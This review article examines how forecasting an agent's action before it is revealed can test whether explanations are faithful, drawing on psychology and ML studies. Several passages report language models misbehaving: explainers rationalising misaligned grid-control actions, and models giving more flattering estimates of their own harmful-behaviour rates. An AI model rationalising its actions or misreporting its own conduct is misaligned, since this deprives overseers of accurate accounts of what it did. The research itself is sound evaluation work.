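# Using predicted agent actions to test whether explanations are faithful to behaviour

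## What faithful, plausible and rationalised explanations are

An explanation of an agent's behaviour is a statement of why the agent did what it did. People want such explanations from software that plays games, answers questions or advises judges, but they usually get them once the outcome is known. One way to check an explanation is a prediction test, in which someone predicts what the agent will do before seeing what it did, then compares both the prediction and the actual behaviour with what the explanation would lead a reader to expect. The idea has roots in social psychology, where experimenters asked how well people know their own reasons, and in machine learning, where researchers needed a way to grade explanations of models whose workings nobody could read directly.

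A simple example illustrates the terms used here. A delivery robot stands at a junction with a parcel on board and 30% of its battery left. It can deliver, charge or wait. The robot is the *agent*. The *state* is what the robot observes, namely its location, the parcel, the battery reading and whether the corridor ahead is clear. Its *action* is whichever of the three options it takes, and its *policy* is the rule that links states to actions. A policy can be random. In exactly the same state, the robot might charge on seven visits out of ten and deliver on the other three, so even someone who understood it perfectly could not reliably predict its action on every visit. The *explainer* writes the account of why the robot acted, and may be the robot itself, another program or a person. The *forecaster* is the person or model that predicts the action, called a "predictor" or "simulator" in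 some papers.

### Convincing and true are different properties

Suppose the engineers know that the robot's policy is to go to the charger whenever another robot is in the corridor ahead, and otherwise to deliver. Battery level plays no part in it. The robot meets another robot in the corridor and goes to charge, but the explainer writes that the battery was low and the robot might not have reached the customer. Most readers would accept this explanation because it is sensible, even though it is false.

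*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes *plausible* explanations, which convince people, from *faithful* ones, which accurately reflect the process that led to the model's output. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a program that learns to write explanations by imitating human ones. Such training rewards text that sounds like a good reason, but nothing in it ties the text to what the model computed. They also describe a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge, because an unconvincing one would at least have raised doubts.

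Two of their guidelines matter for testing. The first is that nobody should measure faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks good. That measures plausibility, and anyone who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and not need the explanation. The second is that nobody should grade explanations against the correct answer. If the robot was wrong to charge, a faithful explanation has to account for the mistake, but a grader who knows what the robot should have done will tend to prefer an explanation that makes the robot's reasoning look better than it was.

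An explanation's usefulness doesn't show that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed basis for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions with the system than without it, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model relied on.

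They do not think an explanation can be perfectly faithful. An explanation is shorter than the process it describes, so it loses information, and the two will diverge on some input. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, so that an explanation can be faithful enough for a particular model and kind of input. "It charges when the corridor is occupied" could be a good account of the robot on an ordinary day and a bad one when the charger is broken.

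### Why fitting the known action proves little

A *rationalisation* is an explanation that is built to fit a known action and does not depend on what produced that action. The explainer need not intend to deceive. The sentence about the low battery is a rationalisation if the explainer looked at the action and the state, then picked the feature of the state that best justified the action.

The problem is that someone who knew nothing about the robot's policy could write a reason to fit whichever of the three actions it took. If the robot had delivered, the same explainer could have written that 30% was ample for a short trip. If it had waited, the explainer could have written that it was saving power until the corridor cleared.

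In terms of probability, an observation supports one hypothesis over a rival only so far as it is likelier under the first. Here the hypotheses are that the explainer is faithful and that it rationalises, and the observation is that its reason fits the action:

$$\frac{P(\text{reason fits the action} \mid \text{faithful})}{P(\text{reason fits the action} \mid \text{rationalising})} \approx 1$$

Both probabilities are close to 1, because a competent rationaliser who has seen the action will nearly always find a reason that fits. A fitting reason should therefore leave a reader about as unsure as before which sort of explainer they have. A reason that does not fit is informative, but fluent explainers seldom produce one. Forecasts are harder to fake, because the forecaster has not seen the action. If the robot has three possible actions, a forecaster with the wrong idea of its policy will sometimes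 predict the wrong one.

### What people report about their own reasons

Psychologists found this problem in people long before it arose in language models. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected evidence that people often explain their choices without any access to what caused them. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. Shoppers preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet no one mentioned position when asked for reasons, and virtually everyone denied its influence when the interviewer raised it. This is usually called *confabulation*. *Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on its everyday forms, defines it as answering a question without knowing the answer and without intending to deceive, when "I don't know" would have been accurate.

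The stockings study is limited evidence on its own because, as Nisbett and Wilson conceded, some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Another study supports their argument better. Students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent. The pairs raised the rate of the expected answers ("Tide", in this case) from 10% to 20%, but the students gave reasons like "My mother uses Tide". The researchers then described the study to people who hadn't taken part and asked which word pairs would have an effect. These guesses correlated positively with the students' reports of what had influenced them, but both correlated slightly negatively with the pairs' actual effects.

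An experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, reported in the same article, quantified the comparison. Women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job. The experimenters varied five factors: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, gave her superb academic credentials, said she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, or said she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated the applicant on four qualities and then reported how each factor had influenced each rating. Observers, who never saw a file, answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect their liking for that person.

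| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of readers' reports with the true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

In the intelligence row, participants' reports correlated .94 with the truth, but this is weak evidence of self-knowledge because observers who had not opened the file reached .98. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were drawing on the same common-sense theories about what influences people, and that these theories happen to be accurate for judgements of intelligence and poor for the rest. They proposed that a correct report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than the reports of observers who have a general description of the situation. By this standard, a true explanation of the robot's action is not evidence of access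 to the policy if a bystander could have written it from the state alone.

The main objection is that agreement with observers does not show where a report came from. Someone who remembers what influenced her will give the same answer as an observer whose theory of people is right. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) called the test confounded because it treats the similarity of subjects and observers as evidence that subjects lack access. This objection is strongest for the intelligence row. It is weaker for the other three, where readers and observers agreed with one another and were both wrong, but those rows have a statistical weakness. Each correlation is calculated from the group averages for just five factors, and averages can hide individuals who knew quite well what had influenced them. Each woman also read only one version of the file, so she could not see what difference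 the coffee made. Smith and Miller, replying in the same journal, argued that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests, and their reanalysis of the Nisbett and Bellows data found clear evidence that subjects did have access.

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), each participant made 100 choices between two homes or two films that differed on nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the real weights by fitting models to each person's choices. Reported and fitted weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 for films. Observers saw all of a participant's choices and earned money for accuracy, but their guesses correlated less well with the fitted weights, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. So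 people sometimes know something about their choices that a well-informed observer can't work out.

It is less clear how far that overturns the older claim. The participants knew from the start that they should attend to how they chose, and the attributes were clearly visible, whereas Nisbett and Wilson had looked for influences that people would miss. Even in the newer experiment, individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. It seems fair to drop the blanket claim that people cannot report their reasons but keep the comparison with observers, which both sides of the dispute now use.

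### Predicting behaviour as a test of an explanation

In machine learning, the related idea of *simulatability* is how well an observer who has the explanation can predict the agent's behaviour. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to work by Kim and colleagues in 2016, and *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) described two tasks for measuring it. In *forward simulation*, people see an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In their version of *counterfactual simulation*, people see an input, an output and an explanation, and must work out what change to the input would produce some other output. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) changed the second task so that the experimenter edits the input and people predict the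 model's new output, which is easier to run on a large scale. For the robot, forward simulation means predicting what it does at 30% battery, and the 2020 version of counterfactual simulation means predicting what it would do at the same junction with 90%.

Forward simulation involves people but still follows Jacovi and Goldberg's rule, because participants predict what the agent will do rather than judge whether the explanation is good, and their predictions are checked against the agent's actual behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg list it among existing tests of faithfulness, under the principle that an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's. The instructions to participants matter. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, told theirs to predict the answers of a "robot" (in fact a language model) and to set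 aside their own views on what was correct.

Sometimes an explanation doesn't support any prediction, and readers can disagree about whether it does. In an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), people read an explanation that compares lifespans but doesn't give the lifespan of either turtles or sharks. Some thought the explanation was enough to predict the model's answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", and others thought it wasn't. To reduce such disagreement, the paper has annotators judge whether the explanation logically entails an output for the new input, and counts the input as "unsimulatable" if it doesn't.

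A prediction test therefore compares three things. The *blind forecast* is a forecaster's prediction of the action from the state, made before seeing what the agent did. The *true action* is what the agent did. The *implied action* is what a reader would expect the agent to do if the explanation were true.

At the junction, a forecaster who sees the parcel, the 30% battery and the occupied corridor predicts "deliver", but the robot charges. The explainer, who knows that the robot charged, writes that the battery was low, which implies "charge" and so matches the true action. If the same model did both jobs, its forecast casts doubt on its explanation, because it had the battery reading and still did not predict charging. The engineers can then test the explanation by raising the battery to 90%, leaving the corridor occupied and running the robot again. A reader who believed the explanation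 would expect a delivery, but the robot still charges.

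## Forecasting the action before it is revealed

Hiding an action from the forecaster is easy with one robot at one junction, but harder in a log of thousands of steps, where later steps contain traces of earlier actions.

### The procedure

The tester picks a moment in the agent's run and gathers what the forecaster may see, which always includes the state and usually some history, meaning earlier states and the agent's actions in them. How much history is enough depends on the agent. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) gives a formal criterion, under which two histories are equivalent if they lead to the same predictions of the agent's future actions, whatever it goes on to observe. The current state is enough if the robot reacts only to the corridor in front of it, because all histories are then equivalent. But if the robot never charges twice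 in a row, the forecaster must also know its last action.

The tester then removes the action and everything that followed from it, and asks the forecaster to assign a probability to each action available to the agent. Once those probabilities are locked, the tester reveals the true action and scores the forecast. One score is weak evidence, especially if the policy is random, so the tester repeats this in many states and averages the scores.

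A tester can also let knowledge of the actions into the forecast by trying twenty wordings of the question and reporting the one that scores best. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) guarded against this in *Strangers to Themselves*, a study of whether language models can predict their own behaviour, by choosing their prompts on one set of cases and scoring them once on another.

### What gives the action away

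The state after the action often reveals it. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Mental Modeling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models*, used a standard exercise called MountainCar, in which a car has to build up momentum to climb out of a valley. At each step the agent pushes left (0), doesn't push (1) or pushes right (2), and the simulator updates the velocity $v$ from the position $x$ and the action $a$:

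$$v_{t+1} = v_t + 0.001\,(a_t - 1) - 0.0025\cos(3x_t)$$

Suppose the car is at rest at $x = -0.5$. Its next velocity will be about −0.0012 after a push to the left, −0.0002 after no push and 0.0008 after a push to the right. Anyone who sees the next velocity can work out the action without knowing anything about the policy. Lu and colleagues also tested their models on this, in a separate task called "deducing last action". Only their other action task, predicting the next action from the current state, is a blind forecast.

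Rewards can leak the action in the same way. If the delivery robot earned a point whenever it plugged in, a log that included the current step's reward would show whether it had plugged in. Rewards in MountainCar don't leak the action, because the agent gets −1 at every step whatever it does.

A subtler leak comes from the wording of the question. A forecaster asked "Why might the robot turn back here?" can rule out a delivery. Reusing a prompt written for explanations causes this problem, because such prompts name the action and may also imply that it was right. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) acknowledge this about their own prompts in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*.

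Language-model agents add one more source, their *chain of thought*, the reasoning text they write before acting. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had a model navigate a grid maze by moving left, right, up or down. They interrupted its reasoning at many points, forced it to choose immediately, and noted the probability it gave to the move it eventually made. That probability averaged 0.35 over the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 over the last quarter. The rise was almost the same when they counted only the text before the model first stated a move as its decision, so cutting the sentence that names the move wouldn't make the rest safe to show. An outside reader might learn less from the text than the model that wrote it, but a forecaster who is supposed to be blind shouldn't see any of it.

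### Who makes the forecast

The same wrong forecast means different things depending on who made it.

| Forecaster | What repeated failure suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The explainer | It has no working idea of the policy, so its explanations may be rationalisations | It understands the policy but handles the format of the states badly |
| A separate language model | The action isn't obvious to a well-read outsider | The model is weak, or predicts what it would do itself |
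| A person | Users will find the agent surprising | The person is tired, or can't read the state as displayed |
| A simple model fitted to past behaviour | The behaviour has no simple pattern in the features supplied | There are too few examples |
| The agent itself | Its statements about what it would do are unreliable | Answering a question about a situation differs from being in it |

The explainer's forecast matters most because only it directly tests the source of the explanation. The other forecasts help to interpret it. If the explainer fails where a separate model succeeds, the state contained enough information and the explainer didn't use it. If all the forecasts fail, the policy may be largely random.

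Fitted models include decision trees, which are trained to copy an agent's choices, and *probes*, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Okcu and colleagues fitted a model that gives each state in the maze a value and assumes that the agent tends to move towards higher values. It predicted 29.2% of held-out moves from activations before the reasoning and 45.2% from activations at the end of it. Chance is 25%. Only the lower figure comes close to a blind forecast. The same kind of model did substantially better when fitted to an optimal planner's moves, so part of the difficulty comes from the agent, which chose its moves with some randomness.

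A successful forecast is harder to interpret than a failed one, because the forecaster may have used information that the agent doesn't use. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) describes an agent that follows the directions on signposts and ignores the distances. An observer can still use the distances to predict how well the agent will do. Similarly, someone who knows that the corridor is always busy at noon could forecast the robot's charging from a clock that the robot doesn't have. The forecasts would be good, but an explanation that mentioned the time of day would be false.

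### Scoring the forecast

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the agent took the action the forecaster rated most probable. It needs a baseline. With three actions, random guessing is right a third of the time. But if the robot delivers at 80% of junctions, a forecaster who always answers "deliver" is right 80% of the time without ever predicting when the robot will do something else. So the baseline is usually the frequency of the most common action.

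In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked language models whether a given edit to a prompt would change their answer. A model whose answer changes after only 5% of edits can score 0.95 by always predicting no change. They therefore report *skill*, the model's score minus the score of a dummy predictor that uses only the frequency of each outcome.

Accuracy also ignores how confident the forecaster was. The *log score*, or surprise, uses the probability $p(a)$ that the forecaster gave to the action the agent took:

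$$\text{surprise} = \log_2 \frac{1}{p(a)}$$

Lower surprise is better. Suppose the forecaster gives deliver a probability of 0.6, charge 0.3 and wait 0.1, and the robot charges. The surprise is $\log_2(1/0.3)$, or about 1.74 bits. It would have been 0.74 bits if the robot had delivered and 3.32 if it had waited. Giving each action a probability of one third would score 1.58 bits whatever the robot did, so on this visit the forecaster did slightly worse than a uniform guess.

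Averages over many visits are more informative. In this state, the random version of the robot charges on 70% of visits and delivers on 30%, so the forecast above would average $0.7 \times 1.74 + 0.3 \times 0.74 \approx 1.44$ bits. Someone who knew the policy perfectly would forecast charge 0.7 and deliver 0.3, and would still average 0.88 bits because nobody can predict the random part. The difference of 0.56 bits comes from the forecaster's wrong beliefs. The true probabilities give the lowest possible average, so forecasters do best by reporting what they really expect. An action with a forecast probability of zero gives infinite surprise if it happens, so it makes sense to set a small minimum probability.

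The log score can also be used as a training signal. *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026) trains a single language model both to act and to forecast its own next several actions, and penalises it more when it gave a lower probability to the actions it went on to take. The forecasting part of the training uses only episodes in which the agent succeeded, so the model is not trained to forecast its own failures.

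### Language models forecasting trained agents

Lu and colleagues tried the procedure with three language models in use in 2024: Meta's Llama 3 in two sizes (8 and 70 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They recorded reinforcement-learning agents, which learn a policy from rewards by trial and error, on seven simulated tasks ranging from MountainCar to a robot arm that moves a block. (Seven is the paper's count, though its table of datasets lists eight.) They used the recordings to make about 2,000 queries, each of which described the task, listed recent states, actions and rewards, and asked for the agent's next action. The models reasoned in writing and then named a single action. They gave no probabilities, which a log score requires, so the results are all accuracies.

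The models beat the one-in-three chance rate on MountainCar but did worse on tasks with larger state and action spaces. Chance is a lenient baseline for MountainCar because a car rocking its way up a hill probably pushes in the same direction for many steps in a row, so a forecaster that only repeated the last action might do well.

Accuracy generally rose with more history up to a point, then levelled off and sometimes fell, as it did for the larger Llama model. Numbering the steps in the history helped on most tasks, which suggests that the models had some trouble keeping track of the data. A pendulum task shows how much the form of the question can matter. Its action is a continuous force, which the researchers divided into ten ranges. When they asked which range the next action would fall in, the smaller Llama model was right at most 10.87% of the time and GPT-3.5 39.19%. When they asked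 for the number and worked out the range themselves, the figures rose to 47.73% and 56.82%, with the same agent and scoring ranges. A tester who saw only the first result would have concluded that the smaller model knew almost nothing about the agent.

The researchers also read the models' reasoning over 50 MountainCar steps and sorted the errors into six types.

| Type of error | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
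|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the task | 9 | 30 | 16 |
| Logic | 5 | 19 | 4 |
| Understanding the history | 3 | 18 | 4 |
| Physics | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Mathematics | 2 | 25 | 2 |
| Missing information | 9 | 10 | 13 |

These errors came from a slightly different exercise. The models saw the last four states and actions and judged a proposed next action, which was not always the agent's real one. The false proposals were included to catch models that agree with whatever the prompt suggests. Measured against the agent's real actions, GPT-3.5's judgements were right 67% of the time, the larger Llama's 65% and the smaller one's 52%. A human reviewer, who graded the same judgements on their merits, gave 60%, 67% and 40% respectively. The researchers attributed the difference to the agent's occasional illogical moves, which the reviewer marked as wrong. Only the comparison with the agent's real actions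 fits Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against grading by the correct answer. With only 50 steps, the gap between the top two models is too small to show that either is better.

The models were told in their prompts that the agent had been "optimally trained" for the task, which makes all these results harder to interpret. A model could do well by solving the task itself and naming the best action, without learning anything from the history about this particular agent. Its forecasts would then fail in the cases where the agent had a quirk or a fault.

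The accuracies are now of historical interest because current models are far stronger. More recent evidence on predicting the behaviour of language models is mixed. Blandfort and Pawar gave Claude Sonnet 4 a record of how often another model had behaved in a certain way under various conditions, then asked it to predict the rates under new conditions. The correlation between predicted and measured rates averaged 0.28 over eight evaluations. It was 0.66 on a test of honesty, but −0.12 and 0.22 on two tests in which the models acted as conversational agents over many turns. These are forecasts of rates, not of single actions, so they can't be compared with the MountainCar figures. They suggest that long interactions remain hard to forecast, even for another capable model with a record of past behaviour.

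### Agents forecasting themselves

An agent might be the best forecaster of its own actions. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Looking Inward*, using a comparison much like Nisbett and Wilson's between people and observers. They finetuned a language model (trained it further on examples) to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of the answer or whether it would be an even number. They then finetuned a different model on the same facts about the first one. If only the behavioural examples mattered, both should predict the first model's answers equally well.

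Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. On tasks that neither had trained on, Llama 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted it with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted it with 36.6%. More examples did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 of them. In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on a different model's answers, without telling it about the change. Its self-predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

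The effect has limits. Before finetuning, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. After finetuning, they still couldn't beat that baseline when predicting features of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review. They also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would give in when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour with 76.5% accuracy.

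Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, internally working out what they would answer and then reading off the feature. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that this would be privileged access but deny that it amounts to introspection in a strong sense, because the model needn't represent anything about its own processing. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar view. This matters for explanations because a model that forecasts its action by running through the decision in advance can be right every time without being able to identify which part of the state decided it.

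Tests without finetuning have mostly found no advantage. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) asked models questions such as whether a sentence is grammatical. Each model's answers tracked its own internal probabilities no better than other models' answers did. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models judged whether they had produced a text at a high or low temperature, the setting that controls how random their output is. They did no better than chance or than other models.

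Zeng and colleagues did train their models, and came closer to repeating the original comparison. Training improved the models' predictions of their own behaviour, but a model didn't consistently predict itself better than another model predicted it. In one pair, Qwen was the stronger model and could predict Llama better than Llama could. A different pair, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, did show an advantage in self-prediction on one task. Most of the questions were about whether a change to the prompt would change the answer, as was roughly the case in the "Are you sure?" test. So the results may be consistent, since models can have an advantage in predicting simple features of a short answer but little or none in predicting what would change their answers. Recent models make plain mistakes about what would change their answers. The researchers added a short misleading statement to a maths problem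 and showed the edited prompt to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which both said that the edit would make no difference. But GPT-5.5 changed its answer from 623 to 622 in nine trials out of ten, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten.

Blandfort and Pawar present the broadest challenge. They tested twelve model configurations, including recent frontier models with and without reasoning, on nine evaluations of behaviour such as caving in to pressure, cheating on tasks and breaking rules. In the version most favourable to the models, each model saw the exact test questions and predicted how often it would show the behaviour being tested. The researchers then compared these predictions with forecasts that did not use the model's knowledge of itself.

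| Basis of the forecast | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answers about itself | 0.24 |
| The model's answers about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

A model's answers about itself fitted its own behaviour only slightly better than other models' behaviour (0.27 against 0.25). The one reliable effect of asking about "you" was to make the answers more flattering. When the models had only a description of the situation, they estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be 0.15 lower than a generic agent's.

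This finding concerns tendencies across many situations, not the answer to a single prompt, so it doesn't refute the finetuning result. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model computes something about its answer while producing it, but that no single computation contains its overall rate of giving in. They also finetuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour and found narrow gains, though the training changed that behaviour, so a model trained this way partly describes how it used to behave. Binder and colleagues allowed for such a shift by testing predictions against the finetuned model's behaviour, not the original's.

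Forecasting an agent's next action is like the finetuning experiments in that it concerns one decision in one state. But an agent may write hundreds of words of reasoning before it acts, and self-prediction failed on long outputs. A tester who asks an agent to forecast its own action should therefore ask another model the same question, with the same information, to see whether the agent's forecast is more accurate. Nisbett and Wilson questioned observers for the same reason.

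## What explainers do once they know the action

An explainer that hasn't seen the agent's action has to predict it, but one that has seen it only has to find a reason that fits. Suppose an explainer identifies four possible causes of the delivery robot's behaviour at the junction.

| Possible reason | Explainer's probability | Resulting action |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the delivery comes first | 0.6 | Deliver |
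| The battery is low | 0.2 | Charge |
| Another robot is in the corridor | 0.1 | Charge |
| It saves power until the corridor clears | 0.1 | Wait |

To forecast the action $a$ in state $s$, the explainer adds up the probabilities of the reasons $r$ that lead to it:

$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_r P(r \mid s)\,P(a \mid s, r)$$

This gives charging a probability of 0.3. If the robot then charges, the explainer can rule out the two reasons that don't lead to charging and rescale the others:

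$$P(r \mid s, a) \propto P(r \mid s)\,P(a \mid s, r)$$

The low battery now has a probability of two thirds and the occupied corridor one third. An honest explainer would name the battery as the more likely reason and add that the reason could well be the corridor. It would favour the wrong reason, since this robot ignores its battery, but a reader would know how unsure the explainer was.

A rationaliser needs only $P(a \mid s, r)$, which measures how well a reason fits the action. It can replace $P(r \mid s)$, the chance that this reason drives this agent, with a judgement of how sensible the reason sounds. The battery and the corridor explain charging equally well, so the action doesn't show which reason is right, and the rationaliser picks the one that sounds more sensible. A forecaster can't do this because it hasn't seen the action.

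*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a language model that writes a plausible reason for a known choice deserves credit for generating reasons but not for identifying what caused the choice.

Knowing an answer can also change how a model judges the question. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They then gave it advice, supposedly from another model, and let it answer again. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when that answer was visible. When its first answer was visible and the advice was blank, it never changed its answer, and it became overconfident without any new information.

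Okcu and colleagues found a similar effect in their maze agent. They interrupted its reasoning and added one sentence asserting that the move it currently favoured was correct. The average probability it gave that move rose from 0.757 to 0.989.

A later explanation doesn't show that a reason existed at the time of the choice. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates this with a guessing game. A user asks a language model to pick a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Several questions later, the user asks for the number. If the model runs without randomness until that last question, it reaches the question in the same state in every game. With randomness switched on for the final reply, it can still name different numbers, so it can't have settled on each game's number beforehand. Shkolnikov calls the mistake of assuming otherwise "deferred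 commitment" and applies the idea to reasons as well as choices.

### An audit of explainers on an energy grid

Raval and colleagues tested what explainers do when the known action is bad. Their agent adjusts electricity generation to follow demand on the German grid. Every hour it updates its estimate of demand and chooses one of seven changes in output, from a cut of 5 megawatts to an increase of 5. It is supposed to choose the action with the lowest *expected free energy*, a score that is lower for actions likely to keep its beliefs accurate and bring about the outcomes it prefers. The researchers ran it for 200 hours on data from 2019–2020.

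Three language models served as explainers: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini, all since superseded. Each received the agent's previous belief about demand, the observed demand, the updated belief, the forecast for the next hour, the gap between that forecast and the agent's expected next belief, and the action, given only as "increase", "hold" or "decrease" without its size. The prompt told the model to act as an expert energy analyst and write one concise sentence on "why the agent chose" the action and what it meant for the grid. It ended by telling the model to focus on practical implications, "not the math".

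The researchers selected 20 *misaligned* actions for each explainer. An action counted as misaligned if it went in the wrong direction, such as a cut in generation just before demand rose, and if the next-best action went in the other direction and scored better in the agent's own planner. This definition is based on how the agent's options ranked, not on harm to the grid, since 5 megawatts makes no measurable difference to a grid of 50,000. The second condition is puzzling because no alternative could score better if the agent always chose the action with the lowest expected free energy. The paper doesn't explain how its agent passed over a better option.

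For these cases the researchers also told the explainers that the action was the agent's deliberate choice. They didn't say the action was correct, though the prompt implied it was.

| Explainer | Wrong actions justified | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 of 20 (80%) | 58–92% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 of 20 (80%) | 58–92% |
| Gemini | 19 of 20 (95%) | 76–99% |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models. Typical justifications were that the agent was saving money, smoothing demand or following the forecast. In one example, observed demand was 49,840 megawatts, the forecast for the next hour was 50,210, and the agent cut generation. Claude wrote that the agent was anticipating a "softer next-hour load relative to current generation" and bringing supply into line with the forecast. But the forecast in the prompt showed demand rising, and the prompt gave no figure for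 current generation. Raval and colleagues report that the explainers got the direction of the forecast right, but this example seems to contradict that.

The audit shows that these explainers rarely objected to a bad action when the prompt didn't invite objections. It is weaker evidence that their explanations were unfaithful, because a faithful explanation of a mistake gives the agent's reason for making it and may sound like a justification. Telling a faithful explanation from a justification would require comparing each explanation with the planner's calculations. The explainers never saw those calculations, so they could at best infer the reason for the choice from the demand figures.

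It is also unclear how much worse the explainers did on wrong actions than on ordinary ones, because the quality scores for normal conditions don't measure the share of explanations that were correct. They combine a rubric, a text-similarity score and a language model's judgement. GPT-4o scored 66.3% and Claude 78.0%; the Gemini figure is missing from the logs. Raval and colleagues treat these scores as the share of correct explanations, and conclude that correctness fell from between roughly two thirds and four fifths in normal conditions to between 5% and 20% on misaligned actions.

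The paper is frank about the controls it lacks. The researchers did not:

- ask the neutral question of whether the action was consistent with the observed state;
- compare the misaligned cases with correct actions from the same period, which might have been just as hard to explain;
- record how they selected the 20 cases, or write down the exact definition of "misaligned" before running the experiment;
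- sample beyond about eight days of a strongly seasonal signal;
- test whether the explanations would mislead a human operator.

They propose three remedies but evaluate none of them, and all three reveal the action to the explainer from the start. The first is to ask the explainer whether the state justifies the action and have it flag the action if not. The second is to make the explainer compare the action with the next-best one. The third is to use two explainers and treat disagreement as a warning, although two models that both know the action could easily give the same rationalisation.

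A blind forecast would need only a small change to their prompt. The tester would delete the action and the request to explain it, then ask for the probabilities of an increase, a hold and a decrease. In the example above, an explainer that saw demand rising would probably have predicted an increase. The tester could then compare that forecast with its later account of a softer load.

### Asking about an action the agent did not take

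In another test, the *swapped-action test*, the tester takes a real state, replaces the agent's action with a different one, and asks the explainer why the agent took that action. An explainer that understands the agent should sometimes object, while one that only looks for a fitting reason will explain the false action as readily as the true one. Raval and colleagues could have run this test by changing one word in their prompt.

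Psychologists have used the same trick on people. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. On three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. After the researchers excluded two people who saw how the trick worked, 354 swaps remained. Participants noticed 46 of them (13%) at the time, and at most 26% when every later claim of having noticed is counted. The researchers called this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

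Independent raters then compared the reasons people gave for swapped choices with those they gave for real ones. They found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty, and the reasons were about the same length. Some reasons could only have come from the substituted photograph, such as praise for dark hair from someone who had chosen a blonde woman. Others could only have come from the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the substituted face was solemn.

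These results are in one way more telling than the stockings study, because Johansson and colleagues knew which face each person had chosen and could identify particular reports as false. Nisbett and Wilson showed that shoppers as a group were wrong about the influence of position, but couldn't tell which individuals were. But the face experiment doesn't show that people had no reasons for their original choices. The researchers drew no conclusions about the mechanism, and they expected that most participants would have spotted the swaps if asked to look for them.

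Choice blindness extends beyond faces. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, swapped jams and teas after shoppers had chosen between them, and the shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even with pairs as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, they detected no more than half. But the reasons people give may not be entirely invented. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a 2021 study in which Rebouillat and colleagues used a brain-computer interface and found that both the evidence behind the original decision and the false feedback influenced participants' reports.

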